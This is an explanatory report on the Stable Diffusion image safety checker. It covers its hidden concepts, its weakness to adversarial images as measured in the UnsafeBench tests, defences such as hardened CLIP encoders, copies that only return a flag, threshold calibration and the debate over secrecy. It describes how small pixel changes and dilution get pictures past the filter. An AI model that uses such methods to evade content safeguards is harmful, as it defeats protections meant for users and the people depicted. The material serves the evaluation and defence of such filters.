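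Rando and colleagues point out that dilution, a less technical method, also works without any knowledge of the concepts. Knowing them might save an unskilled user some trial and error, but the checker's subject was never hard to guess.

The recovered words were much more useful to people judging the checker's coverage. Without them, a developer could test a thousand violent pictures, see them all pass, and still not know whether the filter would catch some other kind of violence. The list contains no violent concepts, so the developer knows that violence needs a separate filter.

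### Why small changes can reverse a verdict

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have known for over a decade that neural networks are vulnerable to such images, and the checker's design gives it no special protection.

Every operation between the pixels and the similarity scores is differentiable, so standard software can compute the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels. Only the final comparison with the threshold switches abruptly from "safe" to "unsafe", and the scores show how far an image is from that threshold.

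Tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels. The encoder receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 colour values. If they all matter equally and each changes by the same small amount in the direction that lowers a score, the total effect is 150,528 times that of one change. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total is only √150,528 ≈ 388 times that of one change. Coordinated changes are then about 388 times as powerful as random ones of the same size. Some pixels matter more than others in practice, but this is why a classifier can withstand visible random noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

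The checker's margins are also narrow. In the rough bell-curve model of the thresholds, an average sexual picture scores only about 0.026 above the threshold. If that threshold is 0.19, the picture's embedding would have to turn by about 1.5 degrees for its score to fall below it. Having 17 concepts probably adds little protection, because many overlap and their scores tend to fall together.

Finally, the rule is fixed and uses no randomness. A picture that passes on one computer will almost always pass on any other that runs the same version, so once someone finds a weakness, people can exploit it until the operator changes the filter.

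### The UnsafeBench robustness test

Qu and colleagues measured this vulnerability in the same study that compared the classifiers' accuracy. They attacked the seven classifiers with public weights: five older ones, including the checker, and the vision-language models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. They left out GPT-4V because OpenAI doesn't provide its gradients, so the test doesn't measure its robustness.

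For each classifier, the researchers drew 500 images that it had judged correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They then altered the images with three standard algorithms (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool), and separately with random noise. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They measured robust accuracy, the share of altered images that the classifier still judged correctly.

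The table gives the results for AI-generated images. It also includes PerspectiveVision, the researchers' own classifier, a version of LLaVA trained further on UnsafeBench. They tested it on a different collection of AI-generated images.

| Classifier | Random noise | Average of the three algorithms | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checker | 0.999 | 0.141 | 0.000 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.259 | 0.000 |
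| MultiHeaded | 0.999 | 0.211 | 0.001 |
| Q16 | 0.999 | 0.143 | 0.001 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.999 | 0.512 | 0.324 |
| LLaVA | 0.959 | 0.568 | 0.469 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.966 | 0.894 | 0.884 |

(The averages here follow from the published figures. Qu and colleagues include random noise in theirs, which gives the checker 0.355 on AI-generated images and 0.413 on web images. The two vision-language models score between 0.563 and 0.725 by that method, and PerspectiveVision 0.912 on the collection in the table and 0.952 on held-out UnsafeBench images.)

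The lowest score matters most, because a real attacker can choose the algorithm that works best. One algorithm reversed the checker's verdict on every image in all three draws, for both AI-generated and web images. Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers built on CLIP are more robust than NudeNet, which its developers trained from scratch. This is true on average, but against the most effective algorithm, none of the five older classifiers kept more than 0.3% of its correct verdicts.

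Most of the classifiers did worse on AI-generated images than on web images. Qu and colleagues found that the older classifiers tended to be less confident about AI-generated images, so a smaller change was enough to reverse their classification. This is bad for the checker because the images it has to judge are AI-generated.

The high scores are less certain than the low ones. A test like this can only set an upper limit on robustness, because a better algorithm might succeed where these three failed. The researchers had to adapt the algorithms to vision-language models, which answer in sentences, and they used a single limit on pixel changes and on computation. PerspectiveVision's score is also surprisingly high for a model that they did not train on altered images. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025)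 reports three checks on such a result. Its hardened models failed completely once the changes were large enough, longer attacks did not do much better, and a method without gradients did not beat the methods that used them. Similar checks on PerspectiveVision would show whether it resists attacks in general or is only hard to attack with these algorithms.

The test also gives the attacker more freedom than users of an image generator normally have. On a hosted service, the checker receives the picture straight from the decoder, so users can't edit the pixels first. They can influence the picture only through the prompt and any other inputs the service accepts. The scores apply more directly when the checker is used to screen uploaded pictures or clean a dataset. For a hosted generator, they show how fragile the verdicts are, but not how often users would succeed in reversing one.

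### Hardening the encoder

The most established defence is adversarial training, in which a program keeps creating altered images and the network learns to treat them like the originals. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider this still the most effective way to harden CLIP, but note that the usual versions noticeably reduce its general abilities. Those versions train CLIP to sort labelled photographs into categories, a different task from the one OpenAI trained it on. Xing and colleagues instead trained it on a million images and texts from the web, and report better results on both altered and unaltered images.

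A method called FARE would suit the checker particularly well. It trains the image encoder to give an altered picture nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain. The 17 concept vectors would therefore still be usable, but the thresholds would need checking because shifts of one hundredth matter.

A FARE version of ViT-L/14, the checker's encoder, already exists. Croce and colleagues compared it with the original on a task that involves picking which of two images is more similar to a third. On altered images, the FARE version was right 65.4% of the time, while the original was never right. The FARE version was also more accurate on unaltered images (87.2% against 81.7%), which is unusual for this kind of training.

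Croce and colleagues also tested detectors of sexual images, including LAION's, which uses the same type of encoder as the safety checker. They did not test the safety checker itself. Their limit on pixel changes was about three times as high as UnsafeBench's. The attacker knew the encoder but not the part of the detector that turns an embedding into a verdict. The two CLIP detectors in the table used a smaller encoder and classified each picture by finding the most similar one in a small set of labelled examples. The table shows the share of pictures that each detector classified correctly.

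| Detector | Unsafe | Unsafe, altered | Safe | Safe, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Hardened CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| LAION's detector and hardened CLIP | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

Hardening raised the share of altered unsafe pictures that CLIP caught from 4.2% to 82.8%, but it also raised the share of ordinary safe pictures that CLIP wrongly blocked from 4.6% to 7.8%. An operator has to pay for the training, though only once.

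In *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which compares defences on 12 datasets, the accuracy of existing defences, including adversarial training, fell sharply as the limit on pixel changes rose from 1/255 to 32/255. Larger changes are easier to see, but that may not bother someone who only wants to get a picture past a filter.

Other defences need no retraining because they correct each picture, or its embedding, when the classifier runs. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compares eight of them on ordinary photographs. On ImageNet, a standard collection, attacks reduced the accuracy of unprotected CLIP from 68.1% to 0.6%. The paper's own defence raised this to 60.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 2.2 percentage points. On CIFAR100, a collection of very small pictures, the same defence reached only 28.6%.

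Such corrections are a doubtful choice for a public checker. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), which proposes one of the eight, acknowledges that attacks designed for specific earlier corrections have bypassed them. If developers published the correction with the checker, attackers could study it and design such an attack.

### Using several checkers

The last row of the table shows the result for two detectors used together, where a picture is blocked if either flags it. They caught 91.0% of the altered unsafe pictures, more than either did alone. This is a cautious estimate, because Croce and colleagues let the attacker alter the picture separately for each detector, while in practice a single altered picture would have to fool both.

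Adding more detectors doesn't help if they share the same weakness. Croce and colleagues also tested DreamSim, which merges three ordinary encoders into one similarity measure. DreamSim caught 95.6% of unaltered unsafe pictures but only 5.4% of altered ones in a slightly harder version of the test. The combination in the table worked because one of its two detectors was hardened.

Many researchers pair Q16 with NudeNet and count an image as unsafe if either flags it. The pair covers more subjects, and Qu and colleagues calculate an F1 of 0.665 for it, but both classifiers failed almost completely in their robustness test. Adding NudeNet to the safety checker would probably give a service very little extra protection against altered pictures.

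Combining detectors produces more false positives. The pair in the table blocked 10.4% of ordinary safe pictures, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. It was also easier to get harmless pictures blocked deliberately, because an attacker has to fool only one of the detectors. After these attacks, only 9.3% of the safe pictures passed. Such attacks hardly matter for an image generator, where users would only be blocking their own pictures, but on a site that screens uploads, someone could use them to get other people's pictures removed.

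### Keeping the checker private

A service can build a private checker by taking a public encoder and keeping everything after it secret. This secrecy added little protection in tests of LAION's detector. The detector caught none of the altered unsafe pictures when the attacker knew all of it, and 28.2% when the attacker knew only the CLIP encoder. Keeping the safety checker's phrases and thresholds secret would probably protect it no better, since the same encoder would still be exposed.

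An operator would therefore need an encoder that attackers don't have, or at least a hardened one. Either could still be fooled, because images altered to fool one model sometimes fool others too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues mention this as a danger for systems that contain CLIP.

Private checkers can also be expensive. Qu and colleagues paid about $20 to classify 1,000 images with GPT-4V, which took about 50 minutes. They usually asked about each image several times with different wording and took the majority answer, which raised the cost further. Outsiders also can't examine a private checker's coverage as Rando and colleagues did with the public one, so they have to rely on the operator's claims or on tests of individual pictures.

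### Enforcement on the server

These defences work only if someone makes sure that the checker runs. A hosted service can do this itself, while a developer who releases a model's weights has to rely on licences. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, the model card for a recent image generator, lists filters for inputs and outputs. The licence requires users to run filters or review the pictures by hand. The company says it may approach known deployers, but it can't approach those it doesn't know about.

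Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that others can run and modify open-weight models without the developer's oversight or suitable safeguards, and that the developer can't recall every copy if someone discovers a flaw. The company therefore also builds protection into the models themselves. It removes nude and pornographic pictures from the training data, then trains the model further to suppress abusive images. Unlike a separate checker, these measures still work when someone runs the model at home without a filter.

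An outside company, Cinder, tested the FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts designed to produce sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. According to Black Forest Labs, the additional training reduced the models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and standard filtering on a server could remove nearly all the rest. The tests did not cover retraining a model to undo the protection. Black Forest Labs expects this to be harder than with other models, but anyone who has the weights can try.

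## Where has the checker been reused, and does it still fit?

CompVis' model card lists 100 Spaces (demos hosted by Hugging Face) that use the checker's weights. Developers have attached the checker to newer image generators, translated it into another programming language and offered it as a service for screening any picture. Hardly any of them seem to have changed the thresholds from August 2022.

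### Which diffusers pipelines load it

In diffusers, whether the checker runs depends on the model. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a reprint of Hugging Face's announcements, explains that each model's repository contains a file listing its components. The library loads whatever the file lists. The file for Stable Diffusion v1.5 lists the checker, but the one for version 2.1 doesn't. A developer who moves from 1.5 to 2.1 by changing only the model's name therefore loses the checker, although the program's code never mentions it.

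In the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, samulik asked how to get the checker back. The reply gave a few lines of code that attach the 2022 checker by hand. Another user tried the code with a custom-trained version of Stable Diffusion. It ran without an error, but the field for the verdicts was "None" for very explicit pictures. Updating diffusers from 0.9.0 to 0.13.1 solved the problem.

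According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, "None" in this field means the library could not perform the check. A program that hides only pictures explicitly marked "unsafe" would have shown all of these pictures. The same page documents a pipeline that steers Stable Diffusion away from subjects such as violence and nudity during generation. The pipeline expects a safety checker by default and can return flagged pictures in a separate field. Hugging Face has deprecated it and no longer tests it.

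The pipeline for SDXL, Stability AI's larger successor to these models, does not include the checker. The forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* gives a function that runs the 2022 checker on SDXL's pictures. The function gives the checker a copy of each picture, and the checker blackens any copy it flags. Whether the function returns these copies depends on a setting that appears to concern only the file format. By default, it returns the untouched originals along with the verdicts, while the other format returns the copies, including the black ones.

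Developers don't always know that SDXL lacks a checker. In *Stable Diffusion Safety Checker Question*, someone planning a public application asked whether to rely on version 1.5's checker or SDXL's. The diffusers pipelines for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models have no component for the checker either.

Hugging Face released diffusers 0.43.0 on 12 November 2026. The first example in its introduction still loads Stable Diffusion v1.5, so beginners who copy it get the checker. People who use the newer models get only the filters they add themselves. Version 0.42.0, from October, added FLUX 3, a generator of video with sound and a program that designs proteins, but Releasebot's list of 48 changes for that version doesn't mention the checker.

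### Copies and translations

Composable Diffusion, a research program that combines several prompts in one picture, has its own copy of the checker's code. The copy on Hugging Face works like the original, replacing flagged pictures with black ones. A note at the top links to the diffusers file it came from. But the link leads to the latest version of that file, which has since changed, so it doesn't show which version the copy matches.

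Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, uses a later copy of the checker in demos of its Japanese models built on SDXL. One of these models, Evo-Ukiyoe, makes pictures in the style of traditional woodblock prints. The main procedure in this copy, which is on Hugging Face, returns only whether each picture was flagged. The demo's own code controls whether to hide the picture, show a warning or do nothing. The same file still contains a separate procedure for ONNX that blackens flagged pictures, but it is now mostly obsolete because Hugging Face deprecated ONNX support in diffusers in October 2026.

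The file has also been copied into other demos. Someone duplicated the Evo-Ukiyoe demo on Hugging Face under another account, including the flag-only code. A demo of SDXL-Lightning, a faster version of SDXL, contained a 137-line checker file, the same length as Sakana's and probably identical. Juno360219 proposed removing it in *Delete safety_checker.py* and gave no reason.

The Bumblebee library rewrites the checker in Elixir. It reads the original weights file using a table that matches the old names to new ones. The new names are clearer, since the thresholds are called thresholds instead of weights. Like Sakana's version, Bumblebee's checker returns only a verdict.

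Returning only a flag makes sense in a general tool, because one application may want to blur a flagged picture and another to send it to a moderator. But if a developer writes no code to act on the flag, all users see the flagged pictures, whereas the original checker blacks them out by default.

### Stand-alone services

In 2026, littletry published a version of the checker on Replicate as a standalone image filter, so people can use it on photographs or on pictures from any model. It has since run about 1,300 times. At an offset of 0.0 it uses the original thresholds, and higher offsets make it less strict. The fork is unofficial, and the licence of the weights still restricts what people may use it for.

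The description's phrase "special-care detection is not relaxed" sounds more protective than it is, because a special-care match alone doesn't block a picture. For example, a picture of a child might match a special-care concept and have a similarity of 0.195 to an unsafe concept with a threshold of 0.19. The original checker adds 0.010 for the special-care match, computes 0.195 − 0.190 + 0.010 = 0.015, and blocks the picture. If an offset of 0.02 applies to all 17 unsafe concepts, the score falls to −0.005 and the picture passes, even though it still matches the special-care concept. To keep the original protection, the program would have to ignore the offset whenever a picture matches a special-care concept.

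Replicate runs a checker for SDXL and FLUX on its website and describes it as protection against nudity, violence and other unsafe content, but doesn't name it. If that description is accurate, Replicate can't be using the 2022 checker alone, because none of that checker's 17 concepts concerns violence.

### A second life in research

Researchers call the checker by several names, so a reader can easily miss that two papers tested the same filter. Qu and colleagues call it "SD_Filter" in their comparison of image classifiers. Leu and colleagues call it "CLIP-distance" in their audit of false positives, and Poppi uses the same name.

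In these papers, the checker is one of the classifiers under test. In others, it is the standard filter for testing an image generator's protection. El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) explain its popularity in *DiffGuard*. They know of no other open-source filter made specifically for diffusion models, and no public documentation explains the filters of commercial generators such as Midjourney and DALL·E. Researchers who want others to be able to repeat their experiments therefore have little choice but to use the checker.

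El Khader and colleagues open their paper with violent and sexual pictures that SDXL produced with the checker switched on. SDXL's pipeline has no checker, so they presumably added it themselves. The pictures show what the 2022 checker misses on a newer model, which is useful to anyone who has combined the two, but they aren't evidence that a safeguard Stability AI designed for SDXL failed.

The paper proposes a filter for prompts instead, trained on about 250,000 texts, including sexual texts and descriptions of violence from film guides. The filter's smallest version has 67 million parameters, less than a quarter of the checker's size. El Khader and colleagues report 8% higher precision and 14% higher recall than four other filters. The filter works with any generator that takes a written prompt, including video generators.

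Other classifiers can easily outperform the checker in a test that includes violence, so a fair comparison would score it only on sexual images, as Qu and colleagues did. Some newer benchmarks don't use the checker. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a multimodal language model to judge generated images, with categories that include violence, hate, humiliation and illegal activities.

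### What results against it say about commercial filters

Suppose a study gets a certain kind of sexual picture past the checker in 40% of attempts. This is direct evidence about services that run the same checker. Other companies' filters that compare one CLIP embedding with fixed thresholds may have the same weakness, if the cause is that design rather than the particular 17 phrases.

The 40% figure doesn't apply to a commercial service, though, even one that uses the checker. Black Forest Labs filters prompts, uploaded pictures and finished pictures on its hosted FLUX.2 service, using its own filters and others from suppliers including Hive and Microsoft. A service might combine the checker with a prompt filter that lets through 30% of the requests in the study. If the two filters made mistakes independently, 12% of the attempts would succeed. The rate would be 30% if the checker missed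 everything the prompt filter missed, and zero if their mistakes never coincided. The study tested only the checker, so its results can't show which of these is right.

A good result with the Stable Diffusion checker does not transfer to other filters. If a study finds that the checker flags almost none of a model's pictures after a new training method, a commercial filter with a category for gore could still flag many of them. Researchers could test the commercial service directly, but the result would hold only for that day, since the company can replace its filter without telling anyone.

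### Do the thresholds still fit?

The checker can run on any picture because its concept vectors come from CLIP and a list of phrases, neither of which depends on the image generator. A reply to samulik's question makes the usual argument for reusing it, correctly noting that nobody trained it on a specific version of Stable Diffusion. But somebody set its thresholds by hand, and a good threshold depends on how similar the pictures being checked tend to be to each phrase.

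If pictures in some style are on average 0.01 more similar to the unsafe concepts, the effect is the same as lowering every threshold by 0.01, which would roughly double the share of harmless pictures the checker blocks.

Such differences do seem to occur. In Leu and colleagues' audit, the share of pictures that the checker flagged varied about fourfold between collections. The collections may also differ in how much sexual material they contain, so it is unclear how much of the variation is due to the thresholds. On Qu and colleagues' labelled images, the checker scored lower on AI-generated pictures than on those from the web.

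Nobody appears to have published such figures for woodblock prints, Sakana's case. The checker could be too strict or too lenient with them. In Qu and colleagues' study, classifiers wrongly passed artistic nudes, which suggests it may be too lenient. But bare skin in a woodblock print is often a flat, pale area of paper, so the checker may respond to these prints differently than to oil paintings.

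Newer generators also produce much larger pictures. Stable Diffusion v1 normally makes pictures 512 pixels wide, while Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a model that generates 4K pictures, which are roughly 4,000 pixels wide. The checker shrinks both to 224 pixels, so a detail 64 pixels wide spans two of the encoder's patches in the smaller picture but only about a quarter of one in the larger. This doesn't matter for a portrait, which fills the frame at any resolution, but in a crowded scene a viewer can zoom in on things that the checker has reduced to a few pixels.

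### What recalibration would take

A host could adapt the thresholds to a new generator without retraining anything. The host would generate pictures, have people label them, run the checker and see which offset gives an acceptable balance of errors. Measuring a false positive rate of about 4% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,500 harmless pictures:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.04 \times 0.96}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}475$$

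About 180 pictures would be enough to estimate the share of sexual pictures the checker misses to within five percentage points, which is accurate enough to be useful. One person could do this in a few days. The program would need to report its internal scores, which flag-only copies calculate but don't return.

Calibrating the protection of children is much harder. A host can measure how often the filter blocks innocent pictures of children, but not how many of the pictures it should block get through, because the host can't lawfully collect those pictures for testing.

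Of these reuses, only littletry's changes the thresholds, and it shifts them all by an amount the user picks. This makes recalibration possible, but actually recalibrating the checker would require labelled pictures and published error rates. The forum replies, the copies and Bumblebee all use the original values. If a developer tests a few pictures and the obvious ones turn black, that shows the checker is running but doesn't establish that it's accurate.

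### Corrections don't reach the copies

Copies of the code also keep any faults it had when it was copied. Hugging Face's file now converts the similarities to ordinary 32-bit numbers before the final comparison, which, according to a comment in the code, keeps the checker compatible with bfloat16, a more compact number format. Sakana's later copy has this step, but Composable Diffusion's copy doesn't, so it would stop with an error if run in bfloat16. Newer models, such as FLUX 3 Image Klein, often use that format.

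The fault in the strictness setting, which makes a stricter filter more lenient with pictures of children than with others, is harder to notice because it produces no error message. Both copies contain it. If Hugging Face corrected it, the developers of every copy would have to find out and make the same correction. Bumblebee lacks the fault only because it has no strictness setting.

New thresholds could spread more easily than new code. Programs like the one in the SDXL thread download the weights from CompVis' repository by name, so they would get the new thresholds the next time they fetched the file, and which images they flag would change without warning. Models that include the weights in their own repositories, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, would keep the old thresholds.

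### What newer open models use instead

Stability AI, which makes SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, releases its most capable models under a licence that prohibits unlawful or exploitative use. The prohibition makes users responsible for the pictures they generate, but it doesn't by itself require a host to install a filter.

Black Forest Labs' licences are more specific. Black Forest Labs supplies FLUX.2 dev with filters for sexual content and for material that infringes intellectual property. What hosts have to do depends on the licence:

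| Licence | Models | Filtering required |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial | FLUX.2 dev, FLUX.2 klein 9B | A filter, or a review of each output before anyone shares or displays it |
| Commercial self-hosting (2025) | FLUX dev models | The same, and the company may insist on a filter that it provides or endorses |
| Apache 2.0 | FLUX.2 klein 4B | None |

Under Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, users must also disclose that a picture is AI-generated where the law requires it. The license does not cover services that deal directly with end users, so a public website needs commercial terms. Under the company's *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), customers must report data such as the number of pictures they generate, and the company can order them to delete a model. Black Forest Labs therefore knows who these hosts are, but it knows much less about the people behind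 the roughly 220,000 monthly downloads of FLUX.2 dev.

A host who attached only the 2022 checker to a FLUX model would be filtering mostly for the wrong content. The licences call for measures against "unlawful or infringing content", but most of what the checker looks for is adult nudity, which is legal in many places. It has no concept for a copyrighted character, and it can't detect whether a naked person in a picture is a real person who never consented. What it looks for overlaps with what the licences cover mainly in its one concept about child nudity. The licences set no minimum accuracy, so a host might still argue that the checker counts as a filter, but would bear the risk. The non-commercial licence makes users liable for claims that arise from missing filters, and it provides Black Forest Labs' own filters with no guarantee that they are error-free.

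Two of the smallest FLUX.2 models carry no such duties. Both have 4 billion parameters and come under Apache 2.0, a general software licence that doesn't mention filters. They belong to the lightweight klein line. Black Forest Labs expects klein models to be the ones people most often run at home, and says they had the fewest vulnerabilities in testing. The model card, *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, lists forbidden uses such as intimate pictures of people who haven't consented, then states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Some hosts filter anyway. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* describes a hosted version with NVIDIA's own guardrail, Cosmos.

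Black Forest Labs released its newest open model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, in October 2026 under another licence, the FLUX Kommunity License, so hosts can't assume the FLUX.2 terms apply. The company says the model has 5.6 billion parameters and that a version storing them as 8-bit numbers runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. A modern classifier like the larger SafeVision would be hard to fit on the same card. The 2022 checker takes up 1.2 gigabytes, which helps explain why developers keep attaching it to models it was never adjusted for.

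## Was it right to keep the concepts secret?

Developers who attach the checker to a new model won't find its concepts listed in the model card. The people who built it had two reasons for withholding the words, one of them reasonable, but neither justified hiding which subjects the filter covers. The secrecy misled people who read only the documentation and barely slowed anyone who wanted the list.

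### The developers' reasons

The first reason, which Hugging Face gave in its note on Stable Diffusion v1.4, is that hiding the concepts makes it less likely that someone will reverse-engineer the filter. This worry is sensible in general, since a spammer who knows which words an email filter blocks can avoid them.

The second reason for secrecy, according to the developers, was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. They explained this, and acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect, when Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the Stable Diffusion team and the researchers who had integrated the model into Hugging Face's software. Several of the concepts are vulgar or anatomical, and a school might not want them in a drawing tool's manual. Rando and colleagues considered this a valid point but thought the disadvantages of secrecy outweighed it.

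The developers had to keep the words from everyone to hinder reverse-engineering, but to spare readers they only had to keep them off the main page, for example by putting them in a separate file with a warning. Rando and colleagues put a similar warning above their own links to disturbing pictures.

In the discussion of Hugging Face's note, a user asked for "at least broad hints" of what the filter detected besides nudity. The user explained that people might want to be sure the model wouldn't generate certain things, or to know whether the filter was hiding too much. Someone tagged two other people and asked them to add more information, but the discussion ends there. The user apparently assumed that the filter detected something besides nudity, and one sentence in the note would have corrected this.

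### Kerckhoffs's principle

Rando and colleagues take their main argument from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A design rarely stays secret for long, because armies lose equipment and prisoners talk. A key is easier to protect, and its owners can replace it if it leaks.

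The checker has no key, and the hidden words couldn't serve as one because the developers couldn't replace them after a leak without changing what the filter detects.

Hiding the words didn't delay attacks, because attackers didn't need them, and the words stayed hidden for only about seven weeks after the public release. If it had delayed attacks, a developer could fairly have argued that the principle suits ciphers better than image classifiers. A good cipher stays secure after publication, but attackers can fool public classifiers at least some of the time, so a developer might welcome even a short delay.

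### What application developers couldn't see

Rando and colleagues also argue that the lack of documentation kept application developers from assessing the risks and adding stronger filters where needed. Hugging Face's note described the concepts only as "NSFW", which people use in different ways. Leu and colleagues, for example, use it for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive material. A developer who understood it that way would have expected the checker to block gore.

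Boykis read the code that compares pictures with the 17 concepts, but she couldn't tell from it what the concepts were. She learned that from Rando and colleagues' study.

A developer could have discovered the gap by generating a few gory pictures, but would have had to suspect it first and then run similar tests for every other kind of harm. It is less clear how often the gap caused trouble in practice, because Rando and colleagues support their claim with a user's question about the concepts on the diffusers page and don't name an application that lacked a violence filter as a result.

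### Hidden lists and censorship

A hidden list can also conceal censorship. Someone who controlled the weights file could replace one of the 17 vectors with the embedding of a politician's name. The new vector would look like any other list of 768 numbers, and users would see only a black square and a warning about NSFW content.

Rando and colleagues make the same criticism of OpenAI, which had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without listing the concepts it blocked. They illustrate the concern about censorship with a Twitter post by Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which had just released its own model with a hidden list.

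The recovered list contains nothing political, so this fear turned out to be unfounded for the checker, but outsiders could rule it out only because they had the list. In the swimwear test, the checker blocked pictures of Donald Trump but none of Joe Biden. Anyone who saw only that result could reasonably have suspected that the developers had added Trump's name, but Rando and colleagues could use the list to show that the pictures had matched "nsfw".

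### One minute and twenty months

Searching for the words took about a minute of computing and some manual work, which would hardly hinder someone determined to get the list.

Secrecy was a larger obstacle for people with no particular reason to look for the words. In June 2024, 20 months after the recovery, Leu and colleagues presented their audit at FAccT, a peer-reviewed conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They wrote that the details of the 17 concepts "have not been revealed", and their bibliography of 73 works does not include the 2022 study.

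Without the list of concepts, the researchers found their results harder to interpret. They had to guess from pictures of sausages and doughnuts that some concepts described similar shapes. They were also unsure why classifiers wrongly flagged so many pictures of children. The list would have given them a possible explanation for the checker's errors, because one unsafe concept and all three special-care concepts describe children.

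The auditors could have found the study with a more thorough search, so the developers' secrecy isn't the only cause of the mistake. Still, CompVis could have prevented it by linking to the study in the model card, which it published after the study came out. According to the file listing on CompVis' page, the card had not changed by November 2025.

### When secrecy is defensible

Some safety lists should stay secret. Publishing hashes of known child sexual abuse images, for example, could help offenders find out which pictures investigators already know about. Stability AI compares every picture users upload to its services with a database of such hashes maintained by the organisation Thorn. It has also checked part of its training data against hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity.

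A developer can know what a database of hashes of illegal pictures covers without seeing the entries, because the law defines the category. The comparison runs on a server, so users never receive the hashes. Each hash represents a particular picture, which is much harder to guess than a one-word concept. Outside organisations maintain the lists, which makes it harder for a company to add pictures it merely dislikes. None of this was true of the checker, whose developers chose the concepts themselves and distributed the vectors to everyone.

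Filters that run only on a company's servers are a closer comparison. Stability AI has built prompt filters and image classifiers for its hosted services. It can keep their details secret because users never receive them, and it can change them when someone finds a weakness. The company also tells users in writing when it acts against them and lets them appeal, so they have some recourse when a secret filter makes a mistake.

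Even these companies can publish which subjects they filter. Black Forest Labs lists sexual content, hate, violence and gore, and self-harm among the subjects it filters on its hosted services. Customers can see from this list which other filters to add, and attackers learn little from it.

Developers can describe what a filter blocks without printing explicit words. Google's ShieldGemma 2, an image classifier from 2025, has a written policy for each category. Hugging Face's *ShieldGemma 2* reproduces these policies, and the one on sexual content prohibits "explicit or graphic sexual acts" and gives examples in ordinary language. A similar description for Stable Diffusion could read: "The checker blocks nudity and sexual content, and is stricter with pictures that resemble children. It does not check for violence, hate or self-harm." This would have answered the user who asked for hints.

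A general description shows what a filter covers but can't explain individual errors, such as the blocked swimwear pictures. Developers could therefore publish one in the documentation and put the exact words in a separate file, as LAION did, but with an explanation.

### What developers publish now

Rando and colleagues recommended that developers document safety measures, keep a public record of known failures, provide a contact for reporting flaws, release models in stages and filter the training data.

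Documentation has improved the most. The technical report *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) names the model's three categories: sexually explicit content, violence and gore, and dangerous content. The classifier in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) uses the categories of a named safety dataset, or a written policy that the user supplies instead.

In August 2026, the French company Mistral released a classifier that uses a policy written by the user instead of a fixed list. According to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the user writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains sexually explicit material, and the model returns a score. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) argues that no single set of categories can be correct, because the same content may be acceptable in one product and harmful in another. *LlavaGuard* describes a classifier that also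 accepts any policy, and its developers have published the data, weights and training code. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, an announcement from a group that supports open safety tools, that most open-weight safety models released in 2026 let users supply a policy.

A written policy is easier to read than 17 vectors, but it doesn't fully determine what a language model does. Someone who knows the checker's phrases, thresholds and encoder can reproduce every verdict, but tests by Piao and colleagues suggest that a language model may not follow its policy so closely. Ponak calls this an open question for evaluation, and warns that a model can score well on a benchmark because its built-in judgement happens to match the benchmark's rules, then fail when a user's rules differ.

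Mistral tried to reduce this problem by training its model on pairs of similar policies, with texts rewritten to break one policy but not the other. The company says a language model can't produce unsafe images in the same way, so the classifier may be worse at telling similar policies apart when it judges images.

### Records of known failures

Developers now publish some of the error rates that are missing from the checker's model card. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 89.7% for ShieldGemma 2 on sexually explicit images, based on about 500 examples for each category.

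NVIDIA estimated its model's false positive rate on three collections that it assumed were harmless. The model flagged 3% of the samples in MMMU (exam questions with pictures), 6% in DocVQA (scanned documents) and 0.1% in AI2D (science diagrams). These collections probably contain few beach photographs, so the rates are weak evidence of how the model treats swimwear. NVIDIA also discloses that it told its annotators to skip very graphic images for their own safety, so users know that the model may be less reliable on the most extreme material.

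A developer can report much better results for its model than another company finds. Google reports F1 scores between 85% and 94% for ShieldGemma 2's three categories, but in Mistral's comparison on UnsafeBench, ShieldGemma 2 scored 54.9% and Mistral's own model scored 81.8%. UnsafeBench covers many more categories, which probably explains part of the difference, and Mistral was comparing its own model with a competitor's.

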